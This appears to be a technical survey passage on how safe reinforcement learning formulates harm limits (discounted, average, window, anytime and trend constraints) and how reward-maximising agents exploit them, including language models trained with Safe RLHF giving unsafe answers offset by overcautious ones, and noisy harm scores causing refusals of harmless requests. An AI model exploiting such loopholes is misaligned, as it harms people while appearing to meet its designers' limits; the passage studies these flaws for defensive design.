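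If the designer wants at most 25 violations in 1,000 steps, $\rho$ is 0.025 and the discounted limit is about 2.5. But the formula assumes that violations are spread evenly over time, and an agent that maximises reward need not spread them. It can meet the discounted limit by staying safe for the first 367 steps and violating the rule at the other 633, which is about 25 times as many violations as the designer allowed.

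### Discounted training, undiscounted tests

The two totals are easy to confuse in software. FSRL, an open-source library of safe learning algorithms, gives its constrained policy optimization agent a default discount factor of 0.99 and a default "cost limit" of 10, a name that doesn't specify which total is limited. If the limit applies to the plain total, it allows ten violations. *Feasible Actor-Critic* uses 10 as the discounted limit for violations in 10% of steps, which allows 100 violations if they are spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, or 770 if they all come at the end.

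The guarantees behind these algorithms concern the discounted total. In the documentation for OmniSafe, another library, the *Constrained Policy Optimization* page builds on discounted quantities. So does the *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* page, which bounds how far one update can push the cost above its limit. The bound is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 gives later steps more weight but multiplies this factor by about 100. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) proves that the corresponding guarantee on reward becomes useless as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

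Researchers often train on discounted totals and test on undiscounted ones. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023), in *ACPO*, trained several existing methods on discounted objectives with $\gamma = 0.999$ but evaluated them on undiscounted averages over 1,000 steps, which they describe as standard practice. A policy can then satisfy the limit it trained on and fail the test. An algorithm can also mix the two during training, by adjusting its penalty according to the undiscounted total while scoring each action with a discounted forecast. With $\gamma = 0.99$, harm that occurs 300 steps after an action gets only 5% of its full weight in the forecast. The penalty may have to rise about twentyfold to deter that action, and it is then far too heavy for immediate harm.

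Agnihotri and colleagues argue that discounted costs lead training towards policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. Their method limits the undiscounted average cost instead. In a task where a simulated four-legged robot gathers objects, it met its limit and earned 41% more reward than constrained policy optimization. This result doesn't isolate the effect of discounting, because the two methods also differ in how they recover from a violation. Another method in the same comparison also limited the average, using an adjustable penalty, but it broke the limit in several tasks and earned some of the lowest rewards.

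Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare the two kinds of limit directly in *SaFormer*. They wanted to make a simulated running robot's motors last longer, so they defined cost as the total torque on its joints. Torque wears out a motor as much in the last step as in the first, so an undiscounted limit is the natural choice. They trained on three sets of recorded data, first with a discounted limit of 400 and then with undiscounted limits of 4,300 or 4,490.

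SaFormer, which predicts actions from the past sequence and the remaining budget, met all six limits. CPQ, another method, met one of the three discounted limits and missed another by 0.2%, but it missed all three undiscounted ones. A third method missed all six. The undiscounted limits were less strict, requiring cuts of 1% to 4% from the cost of a policy trained without a constraint, compared with 7% to 9% for the discounted limits. On one data set, CPQ's cost was higher than the unconstrained policy's. Zhang and colleagues blame Q-learning, which updates each forecast of future cost from its forecasts for later steps and became very unstable without discounting. These results are from 2023 and cover one robot, but they show why a developer might have chosen a discounted limit even for a hazard that accumulates evenly.

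### Harm after the last step

A plain total still leaves out anything that happens after the episode ends. If the delivery round stopped after six steps instead of ten, Late would have a total of 0. The omission is more serious for the car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from a wall. If the episode ends in one second, the car can keep its speed, finish 10 m from the wall and record no cost, even though a crash is by then certain.

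Chow and colleagues observe that most training episodes have a time-out, and that adding a step counter to the state lets the standard model represent it. The counter also lets the policy behave differently just before the time-out. A designer can address this by penalizing the agent at the time-out for the harm that is likely to follow, but this depends on the forecast of that harm. The designer can also require the agent to finish in a recoverable state, which depends on knowing which states are recoverable.

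Resetting a simulator repairs any damage, but physical damage remains when the count restarts. One difficulty of real-world trials, according to *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), is that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan. If a robot leaves a parcel in front of an office fire exit at the last step of one round, the parcel is still there in the next. If someone then trips over it, the accident may not be counted in either round's total.

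Restarting the count also renews the budget. If the delivery robot can end a round early, it can use up its ten units of harm, return to base and set off with ten more. A limit per round then has little effect on the harm per day.

Some systems end the episode as soon as the agent exceeds its budget. McMahan and Zhu point out that the agent keeps the reward it collected before the violation, which gives it an incentive to choose unsafe actions. Suppose a reckless route delivers five parcels before a collision ends the episode, while a careful route delivers four parcels in the full time. An agent that maximises deliveries takes the reckless route. The only penalty is the loss of later rewards, which shrinks to almost nothing near the end of the episode and is the same whether the agent exceeds the budget by 1 or by 1,000.

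### Averages over an endless run

Some agents have no natural last step. Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Regret Guarantees for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Long-Term Average Constraints*, describe a wireless sensor that earns a reward for each packet it sends but uses more power when the signal is weak. It can hold packets back until the signal improves. The designer wants to keep its average power use below a limit for as long as it runs:

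$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d.$$

A limit on long-run average cost rules out an agent that is safe for 138 steps and then violates the rule forever. Such an agent meets a discounted limit of 25, but its long-run average cost is 1, the highest possible. Yu and colleagues also note that meeting a limit on discounted cost does not guarantee meeting the corresponding limit on average cost.

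*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* uses a result from 1962 to show that $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted total approaches the long-run average as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For example, with a constant cost of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted total is 100, and $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, which is the average. But for any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, the early steps dominate the discounted total, while they have no effect on the long-run average.

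A limit on long-run average harm allows any finite amount of harm at the start. If an agent causes a finite amount of harm $K$ at the start and none afterwards, its average after $T$ steps is $K/T$, which tends to zero however large $K$ is. All six example policies have an average of 0 if harmless steps follow forever. McMahan and Zhu also point out that every policy with a finite horizon has a long-run average cost of zero, so methods built for such averages can't enforce a budget on a finite task.

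Even endless harm can average to zero if it becomes rare enough. A robot that hits someone at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has 20 collisions in its first million steps. If each collision counts as 10 units of harm, the average is 0.0002 per step, and it approaches zero as the run continues.

The usual mathematical assumptions also leave out irreversible harm. Agarwal and colleagues assume an *ergodic* process, in which every policy can eventually get from any state to any other, so the starting point has no lasting effect. Yu and colleagues make a weaker assumption, which allows some states that the agent leaves for good, as long as some policy connects all the others. But this still rules out a normal working state from which one mistake leads to permanent breakdown, the case where early harm matters most.

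### Learning to respect an average

Theory for average limits advanced quickly in 2026. According to Yu and colleagues, *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proved *strong duality* under the weaker assumption, which means that the best result with an adjustable penalty equals the best result under the constraint. It also gave an efficient algorithm whose total violation grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps. Yu and colleagues improve this to a square-root bound for problems with a finite number of states, and no algorithm can do better on reward and violation together, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, the bounds for a million steps are 10,000 and 1,000. Neither bound restricts when the violations occur, so they could all come in the first weeks of operation.

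Yu and colleagues' penalty also permits delay, because it applies only while the accumulated cost is above its allowance. An agent that has stayed 0.1 below its limit on each of 10,000 steps has a surplus of 1,000, which it can use up in one long harmful stretch before the penalty applies again. This is reasonable for average power use, but a robot's months of careful driving do not reduce the harm to a pedestrian it later hits.

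### Windows that move along the run

Researchers in formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets its specification, found the same problem with long-run averages. Bordais, Guha and Raskin (2019) explain in *Expected Window Mean-Payoff* that a run can have a good average and still contain arbitrarily long stretches that are far from it. For example, a robot could have bad stretches of 1, 2, 3 and more steps, with a cost of 1 per step, and follow the $n$th with $n^2$ harmless steps. The hundredth bad stretch lasts 100 steps, yet the average cost by the end of the following quiet period is only 0.015, and this figure keeps falling as the bad stretches get longer.

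The *window mean-payoff* objective, which earlier work had introduced for games between two players, requires the average to recover within a fixed number of steps $\ell$. In terms of cost, for every position $i$ in the run there must be some $j$ between 1 and $\ell$ such that

$$\frac{1}{j}\sum_{k=0}^{j-1} c_{i+k} \le d.$$

With a limit of 1, Steady satisfies this at once from every position. Early's running average from the first step is 5, then 4, then 3, and takes ten steps to fall to 1, so Early passes only if $\ell$ is at least 10. Spike also needs ten steps, if harmless steps follow the episode. Late needs only eight, because its costs of 1 at steps 7 and 8 are within the limit, and its longest wait starts at step 9, where the cost is 3. Sliding-window constraints in learning are stricter, because they limit the total of every full window.

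Any run that satisfies the window condition also has a long-run average of at most $d$, because it can be divided into short pieces that each average at most $d$. The first piece starts at the first step and ends when its average has come down to $d$. The next piece starts at the following step and ends the same way, and so on. The condition also caps the size of a single burst. With $d = 0.01$ and $\ell = 1{,}000$, one collision with a cost of 10 is allowed if 999 harmless steps follow, but two in a row are not.

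This protection against front-loading depends on when the condition starts to apply. Bordais and colleagues study a *direct* version, which must hold from the first step, and a *prefix-independent* version, which must hold only from some later point. The prefix-independent version lets the agent cause any finite amount of harm before that point, just as a long-run average does.

The non-direct version is also much easier to compute. Bordais and colleagues find the policy with the best expected window value in time polynomial in the size of the model and the window. For the direct version, their algorithm takes time exponential in the window length. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The difficulty comes from averaging over random outcomes. If the designer asks only for a worst-case guarantee,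 even the direct version can be solved in polynomial time, and that guarantee may be more useful for safety.

### The case for discounting

If each step of a task has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of being the last, the agent reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, and its expected undiscounted total is exactly the discounted sum. Yun and colleagues mention this random-horizon interpretation for their safe-arrival value. This interpretation justifies $\gamma = 0.99$ for a task that has a constant chance of ending at each step and lasts 100 steps on average. In an episode that always lasts 1,000 steps, the same factor weights the last step as if the agent had about a one in 23,000 chance of reaching it.

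Uncertainty about the distant future is another reason to discount. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) argues that shorter horizons and discounting reduce the effect of errors in a learned model, although it calls this part of its argument heuristic. Its result requires a sufficiently high $\gamma$ and short horizon, and under those conditions discounting changes little. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 20 steps, the last step still has 83% of its full weight. Poor forecasts justify relying less on distant predictions during training, but they don't make the harm smaller. A pessimistic budget check, such as Wendl and colleagues', responds to the same uncertainty by adding to the predicted cost.

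The mathematical reasons for discounting are stronger. If no step has a cost above 1, a discounted total can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, even over an infinite run, while an undiscounted total can grow without limit. Discounting also gives the equations for future value a unique bounded solution, as Yun and colleagues note for theirs. Without it, training can become unstable, as it did for CPQ. These are reasons to discount inside the learning algorithm, but a designer can still check the finished policy against an undiscounted limit.

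Whether the limit itself should discount depends on the kind of harm. A company may reasonably prefer to lose money next year rather than today, but a person whom the delivery robot hits at step 900 is hurt as badly as one it hits at step 1. Chow and colleagues discount costs for CVaR limits, because emphasising current costs is more intuitive in many financial and marketing applications. In the same paper, they set $\gamma$ to 1 for chance constraints, because engineers use these to ensure overall safety, where "future threats are often as important as the current one".

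## When good behaviour is allowed to cancel harm

Even without discounting, a sum can understate harm if some of its terms are negative, because good behaviour in one place then offsets harm in another. A designer may give useful acts a negative cost, as in Credit's last step. Negative terms also appear when a learning algorithm's record counts each episode below the limit as a surplus, or when a language model's cautious answers to some users lower an average that includes dangerous answers to others.

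### Borrowing and saving within an episode

A budget of 5 on the final total lets Credit through, although its running total stands at 10 until the last step. McMahan and Zhu instead define an *anytime constraint*, which applies the budget $B$ at every moment of every episode:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every } k\Big] = 1.$$

An anytime budget is the same as an almost-sure budget if no cost is negative, and stricter if some costs are. An anytime budget of 5 rejects Credit at the first step, and it also rejects the other five example policies. A budget of 10 would allow Credit, because its running total never exceeds 10.

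McMahan and Zhu illustrate the constraint with a car that must not run out of fuel. The cost of a road is the fuel the car burns on it, the budget is the capacity of the tank, and a filling station has a negative cost. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres, and the route consists of two roads that use 30 litres each, a station that adds 40, and a last road that uses 20. The final total is 30 + 30 − 40 + 20 = 40, within the budget. But the running total reaches 60 before the station, so the car runs out of fuel on the second road, before it can refill.

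To plan such a route, McMahan and Zhu's method works forward from the start and lists every combination of place and fuel used that the car can reach without exceeding the budget. At each point it keeps only the actions whose highest possible fuel use stays within the budget. The list may include dead ends, such as a place where the car has 5 litres left but needs 8 to reach the next station. The planner rules these out when it works backwards to find the best route. Finding an exact optimum remains NP-complete.

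An anytime constraint stops the agent from borrowing against future good behaviour, but not from saving up credit in advance or from repaying each harm before it causes the next:

| Costs over ten steps | Harm without credits | Final total | Highest running total | Final budget of 5 | Anytime budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, eight zeros, −8 (Credit) | 10 | 2 | 10 | passes | fails |
| −8, eight zeros, 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | passes | passes |
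| 5, −5, repeated five times | 25 | 0 | 5 | passes | passes |

In the second row, the robot clears the fire exit first and then hits someone. The equivalent for fuel would be overfilling the tank. A designer can prevent this by never letting the running total fall below zero, as some alarm rules do. The total then reaches 10 at the last step and the policy fails. The third policy would still pass, although it does the most harm, because a limit on the running total restricts only the harm outstanding at any one time. That is the right quantity to limit for a fuel tank, because a refill fully restores it.

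### Credits that the agent cannot earn

Some negative costs are harmless. Mestres and colleagues use them to turn a limit on the probability of leaving the safe region into a limit on total cost, which is easier to train against. When they trained directly on whether the whole episode stayed safe, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was too sparse.

Suppose an episode has $N$ steps and the designer accepts a probability $\delta$ of at least one unsafe step. The cost of each step is then

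$$c_t = u_t - \frac{\delta}{N},$$

where $u_t$ is 1 if the step is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Each safe step therefore has a small negative cost, which looks like a credit towards later harm. But the same amount comes off the unsafe steps too, so an episode's credits always add up to $\delta$, whatever the agent does. If $U$ is the number of unsafe steps, the total cost is $U - \delta$, and requiring an expected total of at most 0 means that

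$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \delta.$$

The probability of at least one unsafe step is then at most $\delta$ too.

With 1,000 steps and $\delta$ at 5%, a completely safe episode has a total of −0.05 and an episode with one unsafe step has a total of 0.95. Nineteen safe episodes therefore balance one unsafe episode, which matches the permitted rate of one in twenty. Credit's −8 is different because the robot can choose to earn it, and could earn more by clearing more boxes.

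The argument requires an undiscounted total. Discounting shrinks the penalty for late unsafe steps more than the credit for early safe ones. Over ten steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, this raises the guaranteed cap on the probability of failure only from 5% to about 5.2%. Over 1,000 steps, the cap exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. In every episode, an agent could be safe for the first 924 steps and unsafe for the remaining 76, and still meet the limit.

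Mestres and colleagues trained with discounting because it worked better in practice. They also used a smoother cost, which gives less credit to safe states close to the boundary. They show how to restore the guarantee by shrinking the credits, though this makes the constraint more conservative. In the example with 1,000 steps, the credits would have to be about 2,300 times smaller.

### Undoing a good result to lower a penalty

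Cancellation can also make an agent reverse something good. Some designers penalise *side effects*, changes to the world that the task did not require, by comparing the present state with the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) show the problem in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, using a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares.

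A vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a side effect and is penalised. The agent can keep its reward and lower the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, because the vase then breaks as it would have if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

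Their solution is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step, rather than with having done nothing since the start. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so putting it back counts as a new side effect. But this comparison also removes a useful incentive to undo earlier effects. If the delivery robot props open a fire door to get through, doing nothing afterwards leaves the door open, so closing it counts as a further change, even though the designer would want it closed.

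### Safe episodes that pay for unsafe ones

Cancellation can occur between training episodes even when no cost is negative. Let $J_c(\pi_k)$ be the expected total cost of the policy that the agent uses in episode $k$, and let $d$ be the limit. Over $K$ episodes, there are two ways to add up the violations:

$$V_{\text{weak}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big), \qquad V_{\text{strong}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d,\ 0\big).$$

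Suppose the limit is 10 and the expected costs alternate between 0 and 20. The weak measure adds −10 and 10 in turn, so it is zero after every pair of episodes. The strong measure adds 0 and 10, an average of 5 per episode. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) notes that a learner can show no violation on the weak measure while being unsafe in every second episode.

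Common training methods produce this pattern. Suppose the delivery robot's fast route has an average cost of 15 and its slow route 5, the limit is 10, and the fast route earns 5 more reward. Because the fast route also costs 10 more, it is the better choice only while the fine $\lambda$ is below 0.5 per unit of cost. Let the fine start at 0.45 and change by 0.02 for each unit of cost above or below the limit. The robot takes the fast route and exceeds the limit by 5, so the fine rises to 0.55. It then takes the slow route, the fine falls back to 0.45, and the cycle repeats. The successive policies meet the limit on average, but every second one exceeds it. A single policy that chose each route half the time would meet the limit exactly, but the robot never learns it.

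Researchers often prove that such a method converges "on average". This guarantee applies to a *mixture policy*, which picks one of the policies from training at random and follows it for an episode. The guarantee doesn't apply to the policy the agent has when training stops, and it doesn't help anyone the robot harmed during unsafe episodes.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) proposed the strong measure in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. They found that methods that solve a linear program before each episode had good guarantees on it, but these methods need a lot of computation when there are many states. Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty for violations, had guarantees only on the weak measure. Efroni and colleagues left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better.

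### Damping the swings

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a partial answer. They replaced the proportional fine with a penalty of

$$\frac{1}{2\eta}\max\big(\lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d),\ 0\big)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Because this penalty is quadratic, each further unit of expected cost is more expensive than the last, and a compromise between the two routes can beat either extreme. With $\lambda = 0.45$ and $\eta = 0.02$, the robot's best policy takes the fast route with a probability of 75%, for an expected cost of 12.5. The update then raises $\lambda$ by 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.05, to exactly 0.5. From the next episode on, the best policy takes each route half the time, and its expected cost stays at 10.

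In this example the robot already knows the consequences of each route. When it has to learn them, the strong violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. This guarantee requires the designers to supply a policy known to satisfy the limit by some margin. The agent repeats that policy for a fixed number of episodes before it starts to explore. Müller and colleagues think this is realistic in many cases. For a racing car, the policy could be to stay on the track and drive arbitrarily slowly. The quadratic penalty also means that the optimisation in each episode takes more computation.

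In their 2024 paper, Müller and colleagues removed the need for a known safe policy, although one must still exist. They added a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and a term that pulls the fine towards zero. The bonus makes the policy respond gradually to the fine. If its weight is 1 in the robot's route problem, the probability of taking the fast route is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(5-10\lambda)}},$$

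which is 62% at $\lambda = 0.45$ and 38% at $\lambda = 0.55$, whereas the standard method jumps from 100% to 0%.

Müller and colleagues compared the standard and damped versions on small random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They set reward against safety because the constraint would otherwise have been too easy to satisfy. The standard version kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it, while the damped version settled down. Changing the learning rate altered how fast the standard version oscillated, but not how far. On the weak measure, the standard version looked better. They chose the step sizes by experiment, because the ones in their proof would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

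Two later papers reduced the violations further. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, achieve zero violation in every episode with high probability. Earlier methods had done this only for problems with few enough states to list. Their method also works for very large problems, provided that rewards, costs and transitions depend linearly on a known set of features. The agent is optimistic about uncertain rewards and pessimistic about safety. At first, this pessimism can rule out every policy, so the agent uses a known safe policy until it has enough data about that policy's safety. In a simplified version with one decision per episode, Kitamura and colleagues prove that the number of times the agent needs the safe policy grows only logarithmically.

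*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, an algorithm that doesn't require a known safe policy. It combines damping with a safety margin that tightens the limit early in training and shrinks as the agent learns. Earlier work also used margins, but only required the total margin to cover the total error, which is enough for the weak measure. For example, if the margin is 1 in every episode and the errors alternate between 3 and −1, the two totals match, but every second episode exceeds the original limit by 2.

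FlexDOME's margin has to cover the error in each episode separately. Zuo and colleagues prove that after $t$ episodes the error is at most $t^{-1/6}$, up to constants and logarithms. They make the margin shrink at the same rate, starting high enough that it always covers the error after a finite number of episodes, so the strong violation then almost stops growing. The margin also reduces reward, and adding up $t^{-1/6}$ over $T$ episodes gives a loss of roughly $T^{5/6}$.

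For a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds come to:

| Method | Needs a known safe policy | Strong violation | Lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | yes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | no | 380,000 | 380,000 |
| Kitamura and colleagues, 2025 | yes | 0 | 1,000 |
| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | no | near-constant | 100,000 |

A strong violation of 1,000 means that at most 10,000 of the million episodes can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more, since 10,000 violations of 0.1 add up to 1,000. Under the 2024 bound of 380,000, all million episodes could exceed the limit by 0.1. That bound still implies that the average violation approaches zero as the number of episodes grows, but halving the bound on the average takes about 20,000 times as many episodes.

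The omitted constants can be large. For the 2025 method, the bound on lost reward contains the fourth power of the number of steps per episode, which is a factor of 10,000 for ten steps. FlexDOME's bound allows the worst possible violation during an initial period whose length doesn't depend on $T$ but can be long. In the experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the safety margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical one was too conservative. FlexDOME kept violations near zero on random problems with 20 states, while two other methods kept oscillating. With fixed limits, it earned slightly less reward than the better of the two. These results support combining damping with a margin, but they don't test the margin for which the proof holds.

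Zuo and colleagues cite automated anaesthesia as a case that needs the strong measure, because a few severe errors can do irreversible harm. Yet the strong measure adds violations, so one excess of 100 counts the same as a hundred excesses of 1. It also uses each policy's expected cost. Lottery has an expected cost of 10, so an agent that follows it in every episode has a strong violation of zero under a limit of 10, although one episode in ten has a cost of 100. The strong measure stops one policy's low expected cost from offsetting another's excess, but low-cost outcomes can still offset high-cost ones under the same policy.

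### Cautious answers that pay for dangerous ones

Developers fine-tuning a language model can treat each prompt and response as a very short episode. One trained model scores how helpful the response is, and another scores how harmful it is, with negative scores for safe responses and positive scores for unsafe ones. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, maximises average helpfulness while keeping the average harm score at or below zero.

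In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the resulting loophole *safety compensation*. If a model's responses to two prompts score −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the constraint holds, although the second response is unsafe. A model can thus give unsafe responses to some prompts and still satisfy the constraint by being overcautious on others.

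RePO replaces each harm score $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$. The two responses then score 0 and 5, and the average stays at 2.5 however cautious the first response is. Since the new scores are never negative, their average can be zero only if practically every response is safe. RePO trains only for helpfulness on the safe responses in each batch, and also penalises harm on the unsafe ones. An adjustable penalty normally falls when average harm is below the limit, but RePO's average can't go below its limit of zero, so its penalty never falls. It rises with the average harm of the batch, up to a maximum.

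Peng and colleagues first tested whether compensation occurs during training. They chose three sets of prompts on which Alpaca-7B, an early open model, began with an average harm above, near or below the limit. In the last set, nearly half of the responses were unsafe even though the average met the constraint. They trained the model five times on each set with Safe RLHF and with RePO, in batches of 128 responses. At the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with a few under RePO.

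They then compared finished models on new prompts, including versions of a second model, Llama 3.2-3B, and a further method, SACPO, which also limits average harm:

| Starting model | Method | Average harm score | Safe responses | Safe according to GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
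| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has an average harm score of −6.92, far below the limit of 0, yet 23% of its responses are unsafe. Under RePO, 8.5% are unsafe, but the average score is also much lower, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of no longer letting safe responses offset unsafe ones from the effect of greater caution overall. The Alpaca models are a better test because their average scores under Safe RLHF and RePO are similar, and 9.4% of responses are unsafe under Safe RLHF compared with 3.9% under RePO. SACPO's average score on Llama is 4.12, which breaks the constraint, so its result is not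 an example of safe responses offsetting unsafe ones.

The first two columns of results come from the same harm-scoring model that guided the training, and a language model can learn to exploit a scoring model's mistakes. GPT-4o provided a separate check, mostly on different prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. RePO also ranked first in that check, but GPT-4o rated more than a quarter of its responses unsafe.

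### Where to cut off the negative part

The order of the operations matters. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a penalty that ignores negative values, but they take the average first:

$$\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-d,\ 0\big) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-d,\ 0)\big].$$

For Peng and colleagues' two prompts with a limit of 0, the first expression is $\max(-2.5, 0) = 0$ and the second is 2.5. The first penalises the model only when the average exceeds the limit, so safe responses can still offset harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues state that their method ensures safety in expectation, not for each response. They argue that constraining every response would make training brittle by forcing it to concentrate on the worst violation. They prove that if their penalty's fixed weight is at least the highest possible reward divided by $\epsilon$,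 the best policy exceeds the limit on the average by no more than $\epsilon$.

Errors in the harm scores are another reason to average first. Suppose a harmless response has a true score of −1, but the scoring model is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low, giving scores of 2 and −4. Their average is still −1, but RePO counts only the positive parts, which average 1, so it would penalise the response half the time. Enough errors of this kind could make a model refuse harmless requests.

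Pandit and colleagues found such errors in the harm-scoring model from Safe RLHF, the project that also supplied Peng and colleagues' scoring model. In one case, a writer asked how a character might pick a lock. The response offered no method and suggested calling a locksmith, but the model gave it a positive score of 0.80, which classed it as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues' own scoring model, trained on plain "safe" and "unsafe" labels, classed the same response as safe. Better scores reduce this problem whichever order the designer chooses, but only RePO's order prevents cautious answers from offsetting dangerous ones.

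### When netting is appropriate

Subtracting good from harm is appropriate when the two are interchangeable, the harm is reversible, and both affect the same party. Fuel meets all three conditions. A litre added replaces a litre burnt, refilling fully restores the tank, and the same car uses both. Kitamura and colleagues make a similar distinction for a drone, which can tolerate a short period of high energy use but not an empty battery. Even for fuel, the limit has to apply to the running total, because a later refill doesn't prevent the car from running out before then.

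Keeping a fire exit clear cannot offset a collision with someone in the corridor. It doesn't treat the injury or undo the collision, and the people who may one day need the exit are probably not the person who was hit. In safety compensation, the extra caution may not even produce a benefit to subtract from the harm. A user who gets an overcautious refusal is worse off, and the refusal does nothing for the user who gets dangerous advice. Müller and colleagues make the same point about a vehicle that drives with excessive care after hitting a wall in the previous episode.

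A designer can encourage good deeds without letting them offset harm by rewarding them and keeping every cost at zero or above. The robot still earns reward for clearing the fire exit, but its collision uses up 10 units of the budget. If harm continues until somebody repairs it, the designer can add a cost for each step it lasts. A robot that props open a fire door would incur a cost of 1 per step until it closes the door. Closing the door stops further costs but doesn't remove those already incurred, so the robot has a reason to close it quickly and can't gain by opening it just to close it again.

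## Constraints on the trend of harm

Trend constraints, which limit how harm changes regardless of its level, aren't a standard formulation in safe reinforcement learning. Wachi and colleagues don't list them, and Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez divide constraints only into cumulative and instantaneous. Three existing ideas fit the name. A *no-rise rule* depends only on whether cost is rising. A *barrier rule* allows a safety margin to shrink, but by smaller amounts as it nears zero. A *record-based rule* compares each period with the agent's own past.

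### Limiting change alone

The simplest no-rise rule requires that $c_{t+1} \le c_t$ at every step. Random variation alone can violate it. Suppose a robot's cost at each step is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Its behaviour never gets worse, but over ten steps it satisfies the rule only if every 2 comes before every 0, which happens in 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences, or about 1% of episodes.

A designer can smooth out some of this noise by fitting a straight line to the costs in a window of $w$ steps and requiring that its slope not be positive:

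$$\frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)\,c_t}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2} \le 0,$$

where $\bar t$ is the middle of the window. The robot with random costs still fails in almost half of all windows, because its costs are as likely to slope up as down. A designer would therefore have to tolerate small positive slopes in practice.

The six example policies give these results, with a window that covers the whole episode:

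| Policy | No rise at any step | Slope over ten steps | No positive slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | passes | 0 | passes |
| Spike | fails | −0.06 | passes |
| Early | passes | −0.45 | passes |
| Late | fails | 0.45 | fails |
| Credit | passes | −0.98 | passes |
| Lottery | passes | 0 | passes |

Early and Late each cause 10 units of harm, but Early passes both versions and Late fails both. Lottery passes even when its cost is 10 at every step, because the cost never changes within an episode. Credit has the best slope because it begins with a collision and ends with a useful act.

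Spike passes the slope version only because its collision comes at step 5, just before the middle of the window. At step 6 the same collision would give a positive slope. Extra harm can turn a failure into a pass. A robot with a single collision at step 10 has a slope of 0.55 and fails, but if it also collides with someone at step 1, the slope is zero and it passes.

### Why early harm pays

An agent that maximises reward can exploit a no-rise rule by front-loading. The argument has four premises:

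1. The constraint limits changes in cost but not the level of cost.
2. A step with more harm earns more reward, up to some highest possible cost.
3. The agent can choose any cost at its first step.
4. The agent maximises its total reward.

Suppose no policy can earn more reward than one that causes the highest possible harm at every step. That policy's harm is constant, so it satisfies the rule that harm must not rise from one step to the next. The best policy is therefore the same with or without the constraint. If the highest possible harm is 10 units per step, a robot following this policy causes 100 units of harm in every ten-step episode.

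Requiring harm to fall still gives an agent an incentive to start high, because a higher start permits more harm at every later step. If each step's harm may be at most 90% of the previous step's, the best policy starts at 10 units and falls as slowly as the rule allows, to 9, 8.1 and so on, for a total of about 65 over ten steps. An agent that starts at 1 can cause only about 6.5 units in the same ten steps.

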